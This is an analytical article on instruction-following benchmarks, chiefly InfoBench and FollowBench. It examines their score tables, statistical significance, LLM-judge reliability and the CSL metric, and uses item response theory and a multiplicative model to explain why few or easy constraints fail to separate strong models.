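| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.4 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 87.3 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.6 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.1 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 69.5 |

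With the first judge, the scores span 7.5 points on the Easy Set and 14.1 on the Hard Set. The three models that score highest on the Easy Set, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, are within 0.8 points of one another there but span 7.0 points on the Hard Set.

On the Easy Set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.3 points higher than GPT-4. With 690 requirements, the standard error of that difference is 1.6 points, so the two models are statistically tied. On the Hard Set, with 1,560 requirements, GPT-4 leads by 4.0 points, which is 3.3 times the standard error of 1.2.

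These calculations treat the requirements as independent. If results within an instruction have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error on the Hard Set rises to about 1.9 points. GPT-4's lead is then 2.1 times its standard error, just above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. A paired comparison might strengthen the result, but the published totals don't allow one.

The second judge's overall scores were 3.9 to 6.0 points lower. It also put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 3.2 points on the Easy Set. On the Hard Set, GPT-4's lead barely changed, from 4.0 to 4.2 points. The choice of judge therefore changed which model came first only on the Easy Set, where even the 3.2-point lead is only 1.6 times its standard error.

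Another odd ranking on the Easy Set puts Vicuna 13B, a small open model, 3.2 points above Claude 2.1. That gap is also only 1.6 times its error. But Claude 2.1 trails GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Gemini Pro on the Easy Set by 4.4 to 7.5 points, more than chance would easily produce, yet beats all three on the Hard Set. Claude 2.1 may have been worse at short, open-ended requests, or the judge may have applied the Easy Set's subjective questions in a way that put it at a disadvantage, but the scores alone can't show which.

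Claude 2.1's overall rank also depends on how DRFR pools requirements. The Hard Set has just under half of the instructions but 69% of the requirements, so it dominates the overall score, and Claude 2.1 comes third. If each set were weighted by its number of instructions, Claude 2.1 would come fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B.

### Harder constraints or simply more of them?

The Hard Set has more than twice as many requirements as the Easy Set, so it would separate models better even if it were no harder. A rough calculation can take the two causes apart. Six models make 15 pairs. The table below uses the first judge's scores, changes only the number of requirements, and counts the pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors:

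| | 690 requirements | 1,560 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the Easy Set | 7 pairs | 11 pairs |
| Scores from the Hard Set | 9 pairs | 13 pairs |

The actual sets are at the top left and the bottom right. At either size, the Hard Set's scores separate two more pairs than the Easy Set's. With either set's scores, the larger number of requirements separates four more pairs, so by this count size helped more than difficulty.

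But the count doesn't show which model in each pair scores higher. An Easy Set with 1,560 requirements would separate 11 pairs, and five of them would be in the opposite order from the Hard Set. Four of those five involve Claude 2.1. A larger Easy Set would therefore give more confidence in a ranking that partly differs from the Hard Set's.

For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difficulty of the requirements mattered more than their number. Even with only 690 requirements, the 4.0-point gap between the models on the Hard Set would be 2.2 times its standard error. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's true lead on easy requirements were 0.3 points, a test would need about 75,000 of them to detect it. These figures again assume that the requirements are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 within instructions, the Easy Set and Hard Set at their actual sizes separate four and nine pairs of models, respectively.

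The calculation also can't show what made the Hard Set harder. Compared with the Easy Set, the Hard Set has longer instructions, more requirements per instruction, far more number constraints and less subjective wording. Any of these differences could have widened the gaps between the models.

### How much room is left

By 2025, large models scored in the low to mid-90s on the whole benchmark. *Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on its model of the same name, gives these InfoBench scores for eight large models, with GPT-4o as the judge:

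| Model | InfoBench score |
|---|---|
| Command A | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92.2 |

The eight scores are within 2.7 points of each other, and the top five are within 1.0. Even if all 2,250 requirements were independent, a 1.0-point gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so the benchmark doesn't separate those five. It does separate large models from most small ones. Command R7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored between 85.6 and 88.3, but Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.1.

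These appear to be the latest InfoBench scores for large models, and they predate the leading models of December 2026. The best score is 5.1 points below the maximum. It is unclear how many of those points a better model could earn, because some questions are subjective and the judge makes mistakes.

Command A's 94.9 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 89.4 from 2023, because Cohere used a different judge and averaged the scores by instruction instead of pooling the requirements. Such changes in set-up can affect scores more than the differences between large models do. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.6 with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the same model at 78.1, a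 figure from earlier work, and at 76.0 in its own rerun.

That 2026 paper uses InfoBench to compare ways of training a small model, since small models' scores still have room to differ. Its 11 trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct score between 72.5 and 85.0. The top two, at 85.0 and 84.1, differ by less than the 2.1 points by which the untrained model's score changed on the repeat test.

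## FollowBench: adding one constraint at a time

*FollowBench* takes a simple request and adds constraints one at a time, which gives five versions with one to five constraints. This comes closer to isolating the effect of extra constraints than InfoBench, whose scores can't show that effect because its Hard Set differs from its Easy Set in several ways at once. FollowBench has 164 of these series, or 820 instructions in total, and its designers tested 13 models from 2023 on them.

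### How a request grows

FollowBench calls each version a *level*. One series describes three kinds of dog and asks for three more domestic animals. At level 1, the animals must not be dogs. Level 2 adds that they weigh less than 100 kg, level 3 that they can swim, level 4 that they have four legs, and level 5 that they are hairy. The model answers each version without seeing its responses to the others.

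At level 5, GPT-4 named two breeds of cat and the American mink, and the LLM judge found that the answer met all five constraints. WizardLM 13B named a cat, a rabbit and a hamster. The judge found that this answer failed the third constraint because hamsters "are not natural swimmers", although the instruction required only animals that can swim.

Most series add constraints of a single category:

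| Category | Series | What a new level might add |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 25 | the recommended films must date from before 1990 |
| Situation | 22 | the person asking for advice has a small child at home |
| Style | 30 | the answer needs a touch of humor |
| Format | 30 | each explanation has at most 20 words |
| Example | 40 | another misleading format among the solved examples |
| Mixed | 17 | a constraint of a different category from the last |

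The starting requests came from existing datasets and sites such as Reddit and Quora. For many open-ended questions, a language model proposed each new constraint, and people selected or revised its suggestions. Two annotators then checked every instruction, and a third settled disagreements.

Half of the Situation instructions are problems in math, programming, or reasoning about time and space. Each level of these adds details to the problem rather than a separate requirement, and a program checks only the final answer. A model may fail because it is weak at math, even if it has understood everything the request asks for.

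The Example category gets harder by varying the format of its examples rather than by adding requirements. Each instruction contains five solved examples of a task, followed by a new question that the model must answer in the format the examples demonstrate. At level 1, all five examples have the same question format and the same answer format. At level 5, each has its own, so one answer might read "Response: Paris" and another "The answer is: Paris". The model must find the example whose question format matches the new question and use that example's answer format. FollowBench calls the others *noise examples*.

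In this category, FollowBench adds noise to test whether models still recognize the right pattern among misleading ones. Adding more requirements of the same kind wouldn't have worked, because a response can follow only one answer format. "Level 5" therefore means one requirement and four distracting formats.

### Three scores

FollowBench's *hard satisfaction rate* (HSR) and *soft satisfaction rate* (SSR) are the task-level and constraint-level pass rates, calculated separately for each level.

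The third score, *consistent satisfaction levels* (CSL), is the number of levels that a model completes in a row, starting from level 1. If there are $g$ series, and $S_{in}$ is 1 when the response to series $i$ at level $n$ satisfies every constraint, then

$$\text{CSL} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\prod_{n=1}^{l} S_{in}.$$

The product is 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on, so the inner sum counts the levels completed before that failure. A series with a failure at level 1 counts as 0.

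Suppose a model gives these five responses to the request for animals:

| Level | Verdicts | Every constraint satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 100% |
| 2 | yes, yes | yes | 100% |
| 3 | yes, yes, no | no | 66.7% |
| 4 | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes | 100% |
| 5 | yes, yes, no, yes, yes | no | 80% |

Averaged over the five levels, the HSR is 60% and the SSR is 89.3%. The CSL is 2 because the first failure is at level 3, so the success at level 4 doesn't count toward it.

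### Results by level

The table gives task-level pass rates for six of the 13 models, along with their CSL:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 53.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 73.8 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.2 | 60.2 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 2.1 |
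| Llama 2 70B | 59.9 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 2.1 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 60.9 | 46.6 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

More constraints lower the scores and spread them out. The range across all 13 models grows from 28.8 points at level 1 to 40.5 at level 5. With 164 instructions per level, the number of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors rises only from 39 of 78 at level 1 to 45 at level 5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo don't differ by that much at either level.

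GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 4.4 points at level 1 and 8.7 at level 5. The standard errors of these differences are 4.2 and 5.4 points, so the leads are 1.0 and 1.6 standard errors. If the true gaps equaled the observed ones, the gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 570 instructions at level 1 and about 250 at level 5. The extra constraints would reduce the number of instructions needed to separate the two models, but FollowBench has too few even at level 5.

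Because both models received the same instructions, a paired comparison might give a clearer result. The level-5 gap would pass the threshold if the two models' results had a correlation of at least 0.33, while the level-1 gap would need a correlation of at least 0.72. The published totals don't show which instructions each model passed, so readers can't calculate these correlations.

GPT-4's lead at level 5 is smaller on the constraint-level pass rate, at 5.2 points. If all 820 constraints at that level were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the lead would be significant. But failures cluster heavily within responses. Of GPT-4's 25 Content responses at level 5, 18 satisfied every constraint, while the other seven missed 24 of their 35. This implies a correlation of at least 0.5 between constraints in the same response. At 0.5, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the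 lead is only 1.3 standard errors.

The averages also conceal large differences between categories, each of which has the same weight in the overall score:

| Category | GPT-4, level 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, level 1 | GPT-4, level 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 84.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 |
| Situation | 90.0 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 68.2 |
| Style | 96.7 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Format | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
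| Example | 87.5 | 80.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Mixed | 60.0 | 70.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 |

The Format category comes closest to what the designers hoped for, with the two models tied at one constraint and 30 points apart at five. That gap is 2.6 times its standard error, although chance alone would produce one that large in at least one of six categories about 6% of the time. As constraints are added, GPT-4 goes from leading to trailing in Situation and loses its lead in Example.

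Style scores show a ceiling effect at level 1, where GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM 13B and all three sizes of Llama 2 each passed 29 of 30 instructions. At level 5, the same six models ranged from 60.0% to 90.0%. The extra constraints mostly separated the weaker models, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two larger Llama 2 models were still within two instructions of one another.

FollowBench also has a Chinese version with 790 new instructions. There, GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 17.1 points at level 1 and 21.6 at level 5, and the lead is at least 2.9 times its standard error at every level. The two models were easy to separate in Chinese even with a single constraint, which suggests that the language mattered more than the number of constraints.

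### Is each level harder than the last?

CSL measures a model's limit only if a model that fails at one level would also fail at the levels above it. This doesn't seem to hold for GPT-4, which scores higher at level 4 (73.9%) than at level 3 (70.8%).

GPT-4's rise from level 3 to level 4 means little, since its category scores correspond to 116 passes out of 160 at level 3 and 118 at level 4. (Its Situation and Mixed percentages fit 20 and 15 series, rather than the 22 and 17 in the full benchmark.) The average exaggerates this gain because the Mixed category counts for a sixth of the score but has only 15 instructions, and GPT-4 went from six passes to ten on them. In the Chinese version, GPT-4's score falls at every step. Across all 13 models in the English version, the task-level rate falls in 50 of the 52 steps from one level to the next, so the levels get harder on average.

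Within a series, added constraints often don't make the request harder. In the request for animals, swimming is the only difficult condition, because an ordinary cat isn't a dog, weighs less than 100 kg, has four legs and is hairy. Levels 4 and 5 add almost no difficulty. The model also writes a new response at each level, so it may fail at level 3 and then pass at level 4 because it happens to choose better swimmers. This couldn't happen if the judge checked a single response against a growing list of constraints.

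FollowBench measures how often such recoveries happen. Its *failure consistency* is the share of failures at levels 1 to 4 after which the model also fails at every higher level. It was 42.2% for GPT-4, 57.3% for WizardLM 13B, 61.8% for Vicuna 7B and 64.0% for ChatGLM3 6B. GPT-4 therefore completed a version with more constraints after more than half of its failures.

FollowBench suggests that stronger models recover more often because they are less sensitive to the number of constraints. A simpler explanation is that they pass more instructions of every kind. If results at different levels were unrelated, the models' pass rates would give a failure consistency of about 14% for GPT-4 and 52% for ChatGLM3 6B. The actual figures are 28 and 12 points higher. GPT-4's failures persist more than its pass rates predict, probably because some starting requests are difficult at every level.

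CSL ignores every level after the first failure, so it understates how many levels a model completes. GPT-4 completed an average of 3.67 levels per series but had a CSL of 3.3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 3.31 but had a CSL of 2.9. The difference is about the same for both models, so GPT-4 ranks higher on either measure.

A bigger problem is that a model's CSL is not the largest number of constraints it can follow. GPT-4 satisfied all five constraints on 61.9% of the level-5 instructions, yet FollowBench concluded from the CSL scores that even the most sophisticated models could follow instructions with only about three. GPT-4's CSL of 3.3 is an average of very different results, from 4.3 for Style to 1.9 for Mixed, and includes a zero for every series the model failed at level 1.

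A model can even have a CSL near 3 when the number of constraints makes no difference to it. Suppose it has an 85% chance of completing an instruction at any level, and its results at different levels are independent. Its expected CSL is

$$0.85 + 0.85^2 + 0.85^3 + 0.85^4 + 0.85^5 \approx 3.2.$$

This model has five chances to fail, and CSL counts only the levels it passes before the first failure. The model has no limit at three constraints or at any other number. The pass rate at each level better shows how well a model copes with additional constraints.

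### What the judge sees

A program grades just over half of the instructions, including all those in the Example category, and an LLM judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, grades the rest. FollowBench's judge has to find the constraints in the wording of the instruction, whereas InfoBench gives its judge a ready-made question for each constraint.

To make judging easier, the prompt gives the starting request, each later version up to the current level, and then the model's response. By comparing neighboring versions, the judge can identify the constraint each one added. It must then decide whether the response satisfies each constraint and finish with a list of yes-or-no verdicts.

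FollowBench tested its judge prompt on 100 cases covering five categories, all five levels and four models. Three experts decided whether each response satisfied all its constraints, and the judge agreed with their majority decision in 88% of cases. Agreement fell to 79% when the prompt left out the earlier versions of the instruction. It was only 67% with a general prompt that asked for a quality score from 0 to 10, where any score above 5 counted as a pass.

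The history probably helps, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many verdicts changed, which the paper doesn't report. Removing the history led to a net loss of nine cases. On an exact test like the one for MexRegQA, that loss is significant if the two prompts gave different results in 17 cases or fewer.

The FollowBench paper notes that the judge's 88% agreement with the expert majority is higher than the 85% agreement among the experts themselves. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than an expert, because each expert's own answer counts toward the majority. An expert would therefore normally agree with the majority more often than with another expert.

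Errors by the judge can also hide differences between models. If the judge reversed 12% of its pass-or-fail verdicts at random, a true gap of 10 points on the instructions it grades would shrink to 7.6. A bias toward one model would be worse, and GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The scores show no obvious sign of such bias. GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is only 0.7 points in Style, where the judge grades everything, but 5.0 in Example, where the judge grades nothing.

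### Newer models and the limit of five

Researchers were still using FollowBench in 2026, mostly to test methods of training small models. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LsrIF*, compared several such models with GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. A few months later, Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, added Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows task-level pass rates, with the loose version for IFEval:

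| Model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 70.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 55.1 |

FollowBench separates some models that IFEval doesn't. Qwen3-8B leads GPT-4o by 3.0 points on IFEval, only 1.4 times the standard error, but trails it by 14.0 points on FollowBench. That gap would be 2.7 times its standard error even if the five levels of a series provided no more information than a single instruction.

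FollowBench doesn't separate the two highest scorers. GPT-4o leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of at least 2.3. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 4.3 to 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o on all five of the other instruction-following benchmarks in *SEIF*. With the top two tied at around 70%, FollowBench looks stagnated rather than saturated, though two models are too few to be sure, and neither is among the leading models of December 2026.

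Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different judges. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) used GPT-4o and reported 66.8% for a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-32B. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used the smaller GPT-4o mini. The 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 73.4% when it judged itself, more than Claude Opus 4.7 scored in 2026, but that is weak evidence that GPT-4 follows instructions better.

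Whether five levels are still enough depends on the category. In Style, GPT-4 satisfied 98.0% of individual constraints at level 5 in 2023, which leaves newer models little room to improve. Adding levels could give them that room and would also raise the maximum CSL above 5. *IFDECORATOR* found that its training improved scores more at levels 3 to 5 than at levels 1 and 2, so the higher levels can reveal progress that the lower ones don't.

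More levels wouldn't fix the Example category, where additional formats make the right one harder to find but don't add constraints. They also wouldn't reduce the error at any one level, which would require more series. Vasileva describes FollowBench as the closest earlier analysis of performance by constraint count, but notes that it stops at five constraints, relies on GPT-4 as a judge and doesn't work out the mathematical form of the decline. Testing the form of the decline would require a wider range of constraint counts, and preferably constraints of similar difficulty at each step.

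## Why few or easy constraints give strong models the same score

Strong models score alike on easy benchmarks because they pass each easy constraint almost every time. Two models that both pass more than 98% of constraints differ by less than 2 points, and a benchmark of ordinary size can't distinguish such a small difference from chance.

Models almost always satisfy many simple constraints, but not all of them. When Vasileva gave 15 models one constraint at a time, they averaged at least 98% on nine or more of the 36 types, including an exact number of sentences, a bullet list of a set length and a ban on digits. But they averaged only 22% when the text had to state its own word count correctly. Even a single constraint can be hard, so having few constraints is a separate problem from having easy ones.

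*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier instruction-following benchmarks, six of which have between 500 and 1,200 prompts. If a test has 541 prompts, as IFEval does, and one constraint per prompt, a model that passes 99% of them is at least 1.96 standard errors ahead only of models that pass about 97.4% or less, which fail at least 2.6 times as often. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites a 2020 finding that standard language-processing test sets are also too small to support many of the differences that papers report as significant.

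Each way of redesigning a benchmark attacks a different premise:

| Premise | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Strong models pass each constraint almost always | Harder constraints |
| Their scores are therefore close together | Many constraints per task, with credit only for satisfying all of them |
| The test is too small to resolve the difference | More prompts, several responses per prompt, paired comparisons |

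Putting many constraints in one task can also make each one harder to satisfy, which would weaken the first premise too.

### Easy constraints compress the scale

Item response theory places a model's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the *Rasch model*, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

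If ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. As ability increases, this chance rises along an S-shaped curve, steeply in the middle and very slowly near 100%. Ability and difficulty are measured in *log-odds*, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by $e$, or about 2.72.

Suppose one model is one unit more able than another. The table shows how that advantage appears on constraints of different difficulty, and how many independent constraints it takes for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors:

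| Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap | Constraints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | about 32 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 points | about 68 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points | about 133 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points | about 264 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | about 1,316 |

In every row, the stronger model's odds of passing are about 2.72 times the weaker model's. When the weaker model passes a constraint half the time, the stronger model's pass rate is 23 points higher. When the weaker model passes 95% of the time, the gap is only 3 points. The gap also shrinks on very hard constraints. If the stronger model passes 5% and the weaker one 1.9%, the test again needs about 264 constraints.

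The *information* that an item provides about a model's ability measures this loss. In the Rasch model it is

$$I = P(1-P).$$

A constraint gives the most information about a model's ability, 0.25, when the model passes it half the time. The information falls to 0.048 at a 95% pass rate and 0.0099 at 99%, so measuring ability equally well takes about five times as many constraints at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

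The standard error of a score shrinks near 100%, but the score changes so little with ability there that even a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in the ability estimate. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With 541 constraints, it rises from 0.09 units at a pass rate of 50% to 0.43 units at 99%.

### Items that discriminate well and badly

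Items of equal difficulty can still differ in how sharply they separate able models from less able ones. The *two-parameter model* adds a *discrimination* $a$ for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}, \qquad I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

A higher discrimination $a$ makes the curve steeper. Doubling $a$ quadruples the information at a given pass rate (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). Making a constraint harder doesn't help if its discrimination is near zero. For example, if an LLM judge answers a vague question about style almost at random, we learn little about the model even from a pass rate of 50%.

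In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math. They then simulated a training run on one of the six, the common-sense test HellaSwag. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start of the run and very difficult ones at the end. No fixed set of items is best for every model, so they chose each new item according to the model's results so far. On the knowledge test MMLU, this method gave steadier and more valid results than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many items. The models they evaluated were at various stages of training, most had about 7 billion parameters, and none of the benchmarks tested instruction following. The method also can't select hard items unless the benchmark contains them.

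Vasileva applied the same principle when designing constraints. She tested each constraint on its own in a pilot with three models, adjusted it, aiming for a pass rate of 20% to 80%, and dropped it if the rate stayed below 5% or above 95%. In the Rasch model, an item with a pass rate of 20% to 80% provides at least 64% of the maximum information, compared with 19% at a pass rate of 95%. But when averaged across all 15 models, the pass rates for many constraints were far above 80%, so a pilot on a few models doesn't guarantee the right difficulty for the rest.

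Vasileva also fitted a Rasch model to the results. She had to leave out 1,131 of the 4,083 prompts because every model passed them or every model failed them, so they couldn't help rank the models. The remaining 2,952 gave exactly the same ranking as the share of tasks completed. When every model answers the same prompts, Rasch ability depends only on how many a model passes, so the two rankings always match. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that differences in difficulty hadn't distorted the ranking. A two-parameter model could have shown a difference, but 15 language models were too few to fit one reliably.

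### Few constraints leave the gap small

Even if every constraint is easy, satisfying a long list of them may not be. If a model satisfies each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others, it completes the whole task with probability

$$p \times p \times \cdots \times p = p^k.$$

This is the *multiplicative model* of joint success. Consider two invented models that satisfy 98% and 95% of individual constraints, however many constraints a task has. These are the task-level pass rates that the formula gives:

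| Constraints per task ($k$) | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 90.4% | 77.4% | 13.0 points |
| 10 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 21.8 points |
| 30 | 54.5% | 21.5% | 33.1 points |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.6% | 12.7 points |
| 200 | 1.8% | below 0.1% | 1.8 points |

With few constraints, both models complete nearly every task, and with 200 they complete almost none. The gap is largest in between. Calculus gives the exact point, which is where the gap $p^k - q^k$ stops growing as $k$ increases. Setting its derivative to zero gives

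$$p^k \ln p = q^k \ln q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^* = \frac{\ln(\ln q / \ln p)}{\ln(p/q)}.$$

For $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.95$, the gap is largest at $k^* = 30$ constraints per task. When two models are nearly equal, $k^*$ is close to one divided by their failure rate, or about 50 if both fail about 2% of the time. The number of constraints that best separates two models therefore increases as the models improve. If the first two models cut their failure rates tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.5%, $k^*$ would be 305, far more constraints than most requests could sensibly contain.

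These figures assume that failures are independent. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-step systems, gives limits that hold for any pattern of failures. The chance that every step succeeds is at most the success rate of the least reliable step, and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. With ten constraints, the stronger model would complete between 80% and 98% of tasks and the weaker one between 50% and 95%. The upper limits apply when all of a model's failures fall on the same tasks. Each model's pass rate would then be the same as with a single constraint, and the gap would stay at 3 points however many constraints were added. Real failures seem to be much closer to independent than that, since Vasileva found only weak correlations between most pairs of constraints.

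### Fewer tasks, but no fewer checks

A wider gap doesn't guarantee that a test separates the models with less data, because the standard error changes too. For task-level pass rates $P$ and $Q$, the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,[P(1-P) + Q(1-Q)]}{(P-Q)^2}.$$

The next table applies this formula to the invented models. The last two columns show the gap divided by its standard error at the resulting number of tasks, first for task-level scoring and then for the constraint-level pass rate on the same responses.

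| $k$ | Tasks needed | Constraint checks | Task-level gap, in standard errors | Constraint-level gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 286 | 286 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 10 | about 32 | 320 | 1.98 | 2.07 |
| 30 | about 15 | 450 | 1.99 | 2.46 |

Going from one constraint per task to 30 reduces the number of tasks by a factor of 19 but increases the number of constraint checks by more than half. All-or-nothing scoring therefore widens the gap between the models' scores and uses fewer prompts, but it gets somewhat less information from each check, because it treats a response with one failure the same as a response with ten. Counting the constraints individually keeps that detail, so the 450 checks in the last row separate the models more clearly at the constraint level than at the task level, even though the gap is only 3 points instead of 33.

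The loss has a simple formula. When failures are independent, the share of the information about $p$ that all-or-nothing scoring keeps is

$$\frac{k\,p^{k-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \cdots + p^{k-1}}.$$

The share is 100% when $k = 1$ and falls as $k$ grows. With 10 constraints per task, it is 91% for the stronger model and 79% for the weaker one. With 30, it is 73% for the stronger model and 43% for the weaker one.

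Epidemiologists face the same trade-off when they mix samples from several people and test the mixture once. A mixture tests negative only if every sample in it is negative, just as a task passes only if every constraint does. *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance* calculates how many tests and people are needed to measure an infection rate of 3% to within 0.2 percentage points. Mixing 50 samples at a time reduces the number of laboratory tests from 29,100 to 1,349 but increases the number of people sampled from 29,100 to 67,450, which is worthwhile when laboratory tests are the main expense. Unlike the laboratory, a benchmark designer can still use a program to check each constraint separately after the model has responded to all of them at once.

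The table gives the minimum numbers of tasks for a borderline result. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. Miller's formula for planning a test shows that detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about twice as many tasks, or roughly 585, 64 and 30. The formulas also underestimate the number of tasks needed when a test is very small. With 15 tasks of 30 constraints each, a typical result would be eight passes against three, and an exact test that treats the two sets of results as unpaired gives a p-value of 0.13, which is well short of significance.

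Harder constraints reduce the number of checks needed to tell two models apart. Pass rates of 98% and 95% differ by 0.95 in log-odds. If the constraints were so hard that the weaker model passed half of them, the same difference would put the stronger model at 72%, and about 36 checks would be enough instead of 286.

### When longer lists add information

The invented models satisfy each constraint as often in a list of 30 as they do when it stands alone. Real models usually satisfy each constraint less often as the list grows, which can add information about how the models differ if some decline more than others.

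If a longer list lowers both models' scores equally, they become harder to separate. Suppose the two invented models each drop 10 points, from 98% and 95% to 88% and 85%. The gap is still 3 points, but results vary more at these rates, so separating the models takes about 995 checks instead of 286. A longer list helps only if the weaker model loses enough additional points to outweigh the added noise. If the models fell to 80% and 75%, the gap would grow to 5 points, but the test would still need about 534 checks. If they fell to 88% and 75%, about 67 would be enough.

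Harada and colleagues asked models from 2024 to write short Python programs while obeying up to six style rules, including a limit on line length. When the length limit was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Separating the two models would take about 375 checks at the first pair of rates and 22 at the second. In log-odds, the difference between them grew from 1.1 to 2.5 units. The longer list moved both models to a more informative part of the curve, as a harder constraint would in the Rasch model, and also exposed a larger difference between them.

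That is one of the six rules, and Harada and colleagues used it to explain why both models did so much worse than GPT-4o with all six. Their benchmark ManyIFEval adds one to ten verifiable constraints to the same 216 writing tasks. They predicted the share of tasks each of six models would complete by multiplying its pass rates on individual constraints. One version used the pass rate for each constraint alone, and the other used the pass rate for the same constraint in a list of the same length.

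| Rates used in the product | Average error, five constraints | Average error, ten constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Each constraint alone | 21 points | 34 points |
| Each constraint in a list of the same length | 4 points | 2 points |

The first row shows that the rates change with the length of the list, so raising a model's one-constraint score to the tenth power is not enough to predict how it will handle ten constraints. The second row suggests that failures within a response are close enough to independent for the multiplicative model to work well. It isn't a forecast in the same sense as the first, because the team had to run the models on long lists to get the rates.

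Whether longer lists of constraints help to separate models therefore depends on how unevenly they lower the models' pass rates on individual constraints. In Vasileva's tests, each added constraint reduced a model's pass rate by 2% to 28% of its previous value, although limits on response length account for part of that range.

### Would a larger easy test do just as well?

If the only problem is that a small gap takes more data to detect, benchmark designers can collect more data instead of writing difficult constraints and worrying about whether they are realistic. Under the Rasch model, each easy item provides a little information, so enough of them can separate any two language models of different ability.

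Better analysis can also help an easy test separate models. If the weaker of the invented models failed every prompt that the stronger one failed, comparing them prompt by prompt would reduce the number of one-constraint prompts needed from 286 to about 124. An exact test, however, would need about 200 prompts to produce the six disagreements it requires, all favoring the same model. Collecting several responses to each prompt helps too. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten responses per question instead of one reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

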